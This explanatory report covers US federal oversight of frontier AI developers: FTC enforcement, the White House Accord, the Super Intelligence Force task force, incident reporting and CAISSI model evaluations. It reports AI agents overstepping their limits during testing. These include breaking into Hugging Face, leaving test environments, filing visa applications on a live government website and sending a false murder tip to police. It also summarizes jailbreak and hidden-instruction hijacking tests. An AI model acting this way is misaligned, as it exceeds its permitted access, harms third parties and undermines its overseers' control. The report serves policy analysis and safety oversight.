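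Neither test requires proof that a company meant harm, which gives the FTC an advantage over criminal prosecutors. The FTC can also act before an injury occurs, because the law covers practices "likely to cause" one. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in a case against the hotel group Wyndham that the commission could treat poor cybersecurity as an unfair practice. Some experts who spoke to Johnson suggested that the FTC could treat unauthorized hacks by AI agents in the same way.

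An FTC case against a developer in OpenAI's position would be a new kind of case, because Wyndham had failed to protect its own customers' data from criminals, whereas the developer would be answering for its own software's attack on another company's customers. The FTC would have to identify a substantial injury to consumers, including small businesses, and show that they could not reasonably have avoided it. OpenAI could reply that some of Hugging Face's account holders had left their credentials exposed online.

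A deception case would depend on what the developer had promised. If a company told customers that it tested dangerous models only in isolated systems, and knew this was untrue, the FTC could act on the false statement. The FTC can therefore attach legal consequences to a voluntary safety commitment, but only if the commitment is specific and matters to consumers. A general statement that a company takes safety seriously would be hard to prove false, and a company can protect itself by promising less.

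The FTC can also compel companies to provide information. When it suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to file special reports for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of wrongdoing. It used this power in January 2024 to question five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI investments and partnerships, and in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots. Of the powers described here, Section 6(b) comes closest to a general right to ask a frontier developer how it tests its models.

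On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks and had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026). The break-in therefore did not cause the inquiry, though investigators may well have asked about it since. The inquiry may end without an accusation.

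An open inquiry makes it legally riskier for a company to hide information. In 2022, a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony. He had hidden a large data breach from the commission while it was examining Uber's security. An AI executive who concealed a break-in from FTC investigators could face similar charges, and prosecutors would not need to establish who was legally responsible for the agents.

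Most FTC security cases end in a settlement. The company typically agrees to a 20-year order to run a security program and have an independent assessor examine it every two years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks the order. The experts' suggestion that the FTC could fine developers for agent hacks is therefore too simple. For a frontier developer, an order could require secure test environments, logs and prompt investigation of alarms. The terms would have to be precise, because in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required the medical laboratory LabMD to have "reasonable" data security without specifying what that meant.

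Outside assessments have a mixed record. Facebook accepted a 20-year FTC privacy order in 2012. Its outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, a period in which the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica held data taken from tens of millions of users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The order made a large penalty possible, but the regular assessments had not revealed the problem.

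The commission can also cancel its own orders. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the commission set aside an order it had finalized about a year earlier against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews.

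## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force: voluntary commitments and incident reports

The administration's main effort to prevent incidents, rather than punish them, is a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to monitor their own models and let outsiders check their work. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force whose jobs include making sure the companies carry out the accord and deciding how they should report incidents to the government.

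### The four layers

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which designs the chips that most developers use. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

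1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as it wants) during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways."
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
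4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

Because the first layer applies during training, it covers models a company never plans to release, like the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The second layer addresses another failure at OpenAI, where monitoring tools raised an alarm in June and staff decided to let the test continue.

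The accord's design resembles the way public companies check their accounts. Management runs the controls, an outside auditor examines them, and an independent board committee oversees the auditor. But the accord has no equivalent of three safeguards in financial reporting. Financial auditors work to published standards, their opinions appear in annual reports, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

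Under the White House Accord, auditors would check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak alarm system works as designed. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so a common measure may emerge, but they would be writing the rules for their own audits. The findings go to the company's board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to send them to the government or publish them. A company also doesn't have to hold back a model that its auditor considers dangerous, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking any of the promises.

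The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents much of this flexibility as an advantage. A specialist auditor may find flaws before they cause harm, and a company can hire one without waiting for the government to license it. If something goes wrong, the audit may help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. However, a company that chooses its auditor can also replace it with a more lenient one. Even the outside assessments that the FTC required of Facebook did not reveal the Cambridge Analytica problem.

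Cato, a libertarian think tank, objects mainly to the lack of limits on the government. Nobody knows which agency would decide whether controls are "robust," or whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action. The administration might respond to a breach with export controls, which it used against Anthropic's models in June. A company that breaks the accord could therefore face no penalty, or a severe one that no one had announced in advance.

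### Enforcing a public promise

The accord is not a statute or regulation, and a court would be unlikely to treat it as a contract because the government gave the companies nothing in return for their promises. The signatories committed to the measures whether or not the law required them, and wrote that it might make sense to turn them into law over time. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

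The promises might still become enforceable through consumer-protection law. Cato mentions the argument that the FTC could punish a company that breaks them, because the companies made them publicly. To treat a broken promise as deceptive, the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. The accord's wording helps show this, because the signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

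The FTC can treat a company's promise as deceptive even if the company broke it by accident. In 2002 it settled a case against the drugmaker Eli Lilly, which had promised privacy to people who signed up for email reminders about their medication, then accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 of them. The commission treated the promise as deceptive because Eli Lilly had not taken the precautions that such a promise implies.

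Some of the accord's promises would be easier to enforce than others. Whether a company has hired an outside auditor or set up a board committee is a matter of fact. If a company told customers it followed the accord but had done neither, the FTC could act on that statement before any model caused harm. The promise of "robust" controls would be harder to enforce because judging robustness is closer to opinion. The promise to ensure that models do not hack other systems is so absolute that a court might read it as a goal rather than a guarantee.

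A company could also argue that it signed a policy statement at the White House, not an advertisement, and that the First Amendment protects political statements more strongly than commercial ones. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued it over its public defense of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's highest court ruled against Nike in 2002, and the US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without settling the question. A company that had not yet hired an auditor could add that none of the four layers has a deadline.

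These defenses weaken if the company repeats the promises in its sales material or tells customers that it already complies. The deception theory does not apply to a new developer that never signed the accord. Cato suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as an industry standard for all developers. In a negligence case, for example, a victim could argue that any careful developer would have had these controls, but a court would have to accept that argument.

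### The task force and its deadline

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day as the accord. The order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). He announced the Super Intelligence Force separately, in a social media post on October 4, and the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Like the Justice Department's task force, it has no legal power of its own over private companies, but it can advise the president and coordinate agencies that have such power.

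Clayton chairs the group. The vice chairs are FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and are supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

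Each vice chair runs a committee, Clayton said in an interview summarized in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's committee handles incident reporting and response, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord.

The task force has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's role in overseeing it. The report is due on February 1, 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement, or on February 12 if it began when the charter was adopted. The later date seems more likely, because *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting started the period. The White House's summary of that meeting also said that the meeting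 formally established the group for 120 days, so the task force may expire then unless Trump extends it.

At its first meeting, the task force made no new rules but agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability." Clayton said Sacks would lead a risk study. Citing a White House account, Stan reports that the members did not discuss new laws or regulations.

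### Anthropic's visa applications

The task force had to respond to an incident before it had formally met. On October 8, Anthropic told officials that, during testing, one of its AI agents had submitted 20 applications for temporary US visas through the State Department's live website. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The agent did not hack the department's systems.

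Accounts differ on when Anthropic's AI agent filed the 20 visa applications. A State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026, as does HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. If the official's dates are right, the government learned of most of the applications about 14 months after they were filed. If the other dates are right, the delay was about two months.

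Anthropic found most of the cases it disclosed that week by reviewing test records. The review began in July with hacking tests, in which models were not supposed to reach the internet, and later included tests in which Anthropic had given them access. In one case, a model could not use the practice version of a government form, so it found the real website of an agency, which Anthropic did not name, and submitted the form there. Anthropic calls this behavior "persistence," meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). An agent needs no hacking skill to fill in a form, so a safety rule that covered only tests of dangerous abilities could miss this kind of incident.

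In another incident from the same review, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, while inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site's spam filter caught it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

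The notice came 81 days after the event, but for the first 72 of those days Anthropic did not know what its model had done. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started at discovery would have brought the notice forward by only six days. To learn of such incidents much sooner, officials would have to require developers to monitor their agents more closely, which goes beyond a duty to report.

Clayton said that the task force immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. HuffPost Greece reports that the task force publicly described the incidents as unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems. Anthropic maintained that the incidents had minimal real-world effect, but it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detected such behavior. It had already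 cut off access for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. It is hard to know how much the task force contributed to this, because Anthropic had started the review and contacted the officials itself.

### Clayton's plan for incident reports

On October 9, the task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent further failures. It said this process was "not optional," but PJ Media points out that the statement specified no penalty for failing to report.

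Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. But failing to report an accident to the government does not usually violate the laws those agencies enforce. A company that does report one commits a crime if it knowingly lies about something important.

According to the White House, Michael's committee will develop ways for companies to give the government early warnings and regular notices of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues." Users constantly attempt jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If companies had to report every case, officials would struggle to find the serious ones, so the committee will need a threshold. A threshold based on damage would probably exclude the visa applications, even though they were a useful warning about how the agents behave. The task force will also review how agencies now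 receive such notices and how they could respond under existing powers, according to Townhall (2026).

The charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require companies to report. Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider this, according to MeriTalk. A general requirement would almost certainly need a new statute.

The task force will also have to decide what officials may do with the reports. Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" discussions with developers, but Ferguson heads the FTC, which is already investigating several of them. If a report could become evidence in an FTC case, company lawyers may advise disclosing as little as possible.

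Congress faced the same problem in 2022 with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It directed a Homeland Security agency to require reports within 72 hours, and largely barred regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. Similar protection might persuade AI developers to report more, although investigators would then need other evidence to penalize anyone.

### An intelligence chief as coordinator

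Clayton has access to information that a civilian regulator might not. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that the Director of National Intelligence is the president's principal intelligence adviser and coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Those agencies are well placed to learn whether a foreign government has stolen a model or is using one in an attack. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, an intelligence chief could help determine whether the attack came from abroad and could privately warn developers about threats that the government cannot discuss in public.

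Clayton can also act quickly, because the task force reports directly to the White House and did not need Congress to create it. It issued its warning to the industry the day after Anthropic contacted officials about the visa applications. He also has regulatory experience, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions. He has cited the SEC's and the Federal Reserve's approaches to risk management as models for AI. He is not an AI researcher, though, and would need technical advice from bodies such as CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center.

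The main drawback of putting an intelligence official in charge is secrecy. Intelligence agencies classify much of what they learn, while incident reports are most useful when other developers can read them. If the government classified the explanation of how OpenAI's agents had escaped, for example, other companies could not use it to fix weaknesses in their own test environments. Officials can reduce this problem by publishing unclassified versions, as US agencies often do with warnings about foreign hackers. When the task force started, the White House released few details, and much of what the public knew about the charter came from press reports.

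Clayton also has much less legal power over AI developers than he had over financial firms at the SEC. As intelligence director, he cannot write rules for them, inspect them or fine them. Among the task force's four leaders, only Ferguson heads an agency with general enforcement powers over private companies, although the Pentagon has influence over those that want its contracts.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's criticism is hard to answer because Trump or a later president could dissolve the task force as easily as Trump created it.

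The task force must also keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans from it, and according to Townhall, the task force's mission includes avoiding overregulation. Clayton sees little conflict between these aims because he believes falling behind would increase the danger from foreign adversaries. His argument is stronger for foreign threats than for accidents in American laboratories, where the safest response may be to stop a test.

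The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974. Congress then abolished it and created a separate safety regulator, partly because critics believed that promoting the industry had weakened the commission's oversight. The Super Intelligence Force will advise Trump on how far the government should regulate AI, though it is not a regulator. Its report is supposed to cover the possible consequences of regulating too much.

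## Government testing before release: the Commerce Department's AI center

Clayton's task force has no laboratory of its own but can get technical advice from the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its present name in autumn 2026, so most of its published work appeared under the older names.

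In 2025 the Commerce Department described the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of their models. It cannot issue rules or fines, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not written the center's duties into law.

### How an evaluation works

The center evaluates unreleased American models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give officials early access for national security reviews. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's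 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The cooperation seems to have continued, since Google said in July that it had given the government a new model before release.

The center can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because the developer publishes the files and anyone can run the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), one of the center's most detailed public reports, covers such a model. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and Hugging Face used it a month later to analyze the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The report, published after the model's release, describes the center's tests and compares GLM-5.2 with American models.

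The center downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, and used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. To test ability, it used versions of the American models without their system-level safeguards, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. Testers want these filters off because they can't see what a model would have done with a blocked request. The models could still refuse requests because the center left their built-in safety training in place, so some scores may understate their abilities.

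To check its setup, the center first repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and got matching results. It then ran tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
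| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on the science questions but was far behind on PortBench, which the center wrote and keeps private. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on the answers to a public test. Z.ai claimed that its model's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but the center measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Small differences in score mean less, since a joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute later in July put GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on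 ExploitBench, about three points higher than in the table.

To combine the scores, the center uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center finds the scores that best fit all its results and converts them to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, CAISI (2026) estimated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model at 800. That gap implies that DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7 percent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

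Officials can also use the scale to estimate how far one country's models trail another's. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model appeared to be about two months behind the leading American ones. The center, which had chosen its tests before seeing any results, estimated the gap at eight months.

The GLM-5.2 evaluation also covered misuse. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask a model to develop attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the center's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. Testers also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether an outsider could hijack the model while it worked for someone else. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded, though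 the American models resisted the center's own attacks for longer.

The report describes GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model released in February, but it has no pass mark and does not assess how dangerous that ability is. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safety training, so a good safeguards score offers limited reassurance.

The center completed the assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2's release and published it nine days later, according to CAISI (2026). Thirty days is therefore enough for a standard set of tests, at least when testers can download the model and don't have to negotiate over access. They can do less when time or access is short. The joint assessment with the UK institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*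 (2026) was based on a selected set of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

In one test, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for an attacker.

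These tests mainly measure what a model can do, and what it will agree to do, when given a task. They reveal much less about what an agent might do unasked, such as leaving its test environment or filing a visa application on a live government website. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher of agent evaluations, says in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He argues that testers must examine every step an agent takes, because an agent can complete its task correctly but make a serious mistake along the way.

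Test results for an unreleased American model can go to the developer and government officials without being made public. However, in late 2024, the center and the UK institute published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### The 30-day review

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the June order that made AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors. It also set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, and gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the review. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. CISA, part of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian networks.

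The review starts with a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The director of the NSA then consults other officials and decides whether the result makes the model a "covered frontier model." The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive the model early. In theory, these partners can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a comparable model.

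The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, to the officials whom the three agencies must consult.

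The order is public, but most of the details needed to judge the review are secret. The test and the threshold for coverage are classified. The order does not classify the framework that sets out the procedure. The White House said it finished the framework by the deadline, but it decided not to publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

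The public knows about the framework only from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither criterion clearly. The government must store the models in high-security environments, log who uses them and limit its employees' access. Several officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

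Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit model versions close to the ones they planned to release. Testing a near-final version shows more accurately what customers will receive. But by that stage the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and any problem that requires more training will be expensive to fix.

In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy also affects companies not invited to the briefings. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models were covered or who the trusted partners were. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, but it cannot plan ahead without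 seeing the threshold.

A column in Semafor defended the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the review is really meant to give the government early notice of new capabilities. If those include new ways to attack or defend computers, officials have good reason to keep the findings private. This is a fair argument for classifying particular findings and test questions, but a weaker one for withholding the procedure, such as how a company submits a model and how long officials may keep it. If the purpose is early notice, a completed review should not reassure the public that a model is safe.

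### What officials can do about a bad result

Neither CAISSI nor the 30-day review can stop a release. The order rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory license or approval, and it sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part or ignores the findings.

Officials can still ask the developer to delay the model, strengthen its safeguards or offer it to fewer customers. They can also use the time to protect likely targets. The order directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes, which may reduce the damage from a model that finds such flaws quickly. This works less well for dangers with no software fix, such as advice on making a biological weapon.

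The government can also decline to buy the model. NIST lists an agreement under which the center helps the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. Losing federal contracts would hurt a company that depends on them but would not keep the model off the market.

A White House request can have more influence than the order's wording suggests. Transformer reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but builds substantial machinery for government review. Companies also know that officials have other powers, because in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Such pressure can work quickly, but a company that objects has no published standard to cite and no right under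 the order to challenge the government in court.

### A small center and a larger British one

CAISSI has few resources for this work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, Transformer gave a higher estimate of about $15 million for the year, which included half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. By that estimate, the UK institute had almost six times as much money. It also had more than three times as many staff.

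The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the center as well, and it still had no permanent director in November. Its technical staff have a strong reputation, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. But the Associated Press reports that the center has lost staff, and few researchers would give up an industry salary for an office with an uncertain future.

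In June, the administration told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to reconsider. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help outside researchers and that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

The halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments appeared in July and included scores for American models. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work, which OpenAI failed to do in July. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)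 invited comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift," the extra help that a model gives a person with a task.

The center has not published an evaluation of a new American model since June, and this is the most important gap for overseeing frontier developers. Its evaluations of Chinese models have also become narrower. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* identified censorship as a problem. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that the center no longer published such findings. He asked why, and whether the center would test for propaganda in future (Khanna 2026).

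The UK institute also relies on voluntary access and has no power to block a model, but its findings are much more visible. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the American center. Companies decide what to include in these reports, and some of the center's findings may be secret, so the reports are not a reliable count of what each body has found. In December 2025, the UK institute also published a report on trends across the many frontier models it had tested.

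Congress has considered strengthening the American center. In late June, the House Science Committee approved changes to the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A separate draft, which its sponsors had not introduced as of July, would authorize $100 million and have the center license private auditors. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. A legal basis would make it harder for a president to abolish or neglect the center, but developers could still refuse its requests unless the law also required them to cooperate.

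### Moving closer to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally. The center remains part of the Commerce Department, so it is unclear who would settle a disagreement between the White House and Commerce over a test.

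Critics fear that the president's advisers could soften or suppress findings that embarrass a favored company or slow an industry Trump wants to promote. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect because it may leave no written order for Congress to examine. The White House had already removed one director within days, and the publication halt came months before the move.

Others see a chance for the center to gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders should be more involved in decisions about AI. Some evidence supports this view. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, but its results had little effect on the decision. The center's experts might at least have corrected technical mistakes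 if they had taken part.

Both readings could be right, since the center could gain influence while losing independence. It also had little independence to lose, because the administration already controlled its leadership, budget and publications. The UK institute works closely with political leaders and continues to publish. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Requiring the center's scientists to release their unclassified findings by a fixed date would protect them better than keeping their offices in the Commerce Department.

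### Choices in organizing government tests

The first choice is which agency should do the testing. The NSA has expert hackers, secret knowledge of foreign attacks and secure places to keep a model. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. The agency reportedly kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years to exploit it. After the agency's tools leaked, criminals and foreign governments used the same flaw, most famously in the WannaCry attack of 2017. A memorandum that Trump signed on June 5, 2026, adds to this conflict of interest. It directs intelligence and security agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that their staff get new models faster, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

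A technical agency can study a wider range of dangers than the order's classified test, which covers only hacking, and can share more of what it learns. CAISI also works on biology, chemistry and agent behavior. But the center is also industry's contact in government, which creates its own conflict of interest. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to both arrangements and proposes a network of publicly funded research institutes independent of the companies and the intelligence agencies.

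Budd proposes that the NSA and CAISSI work together, as they did on the October guidance. The NSA could handle tests that depend on secret information, and CAISSI could handle the rest. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department because they worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

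The government must also decide how much of the work to give to contractors. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway, so federal staff alone may struggle to write new tests quickly enough. CAISSI has worked with Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests, on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October that Scale had tested about 30 models on the questions. The models usually answered even when they identified possible harmful uses, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

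This work is useful, and a $10 million office might not have managed it alone. But Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, and contractors in this field often depend on the companies whose products they test. Officials can reduce this conflict of interest by buying the questions and running the tests themselves. Other proposals would rely on private evaluators that the government licenses, or on a watchdog that the industry funds.

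Another choice is whether the people who test a model should also decide what happens to it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards, so its findings can lead directly to new rules. But developers may share less with testers who can block their products, and testers may hesitate to report a danger if they would take the blame for an expensive delay.

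In air safety, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot regulate airlines. The Transportation Department does not have to accept the board's recommendations, but it must answer each one in writing within 90 days. Federal oversight of frontier AI also separates testing from regulation, but officials have no duty to respond to the testers' findings. Requiring a written response would leave decisions about a model to elected leaders and their appointees, while making it harder for them to ignore a warning.

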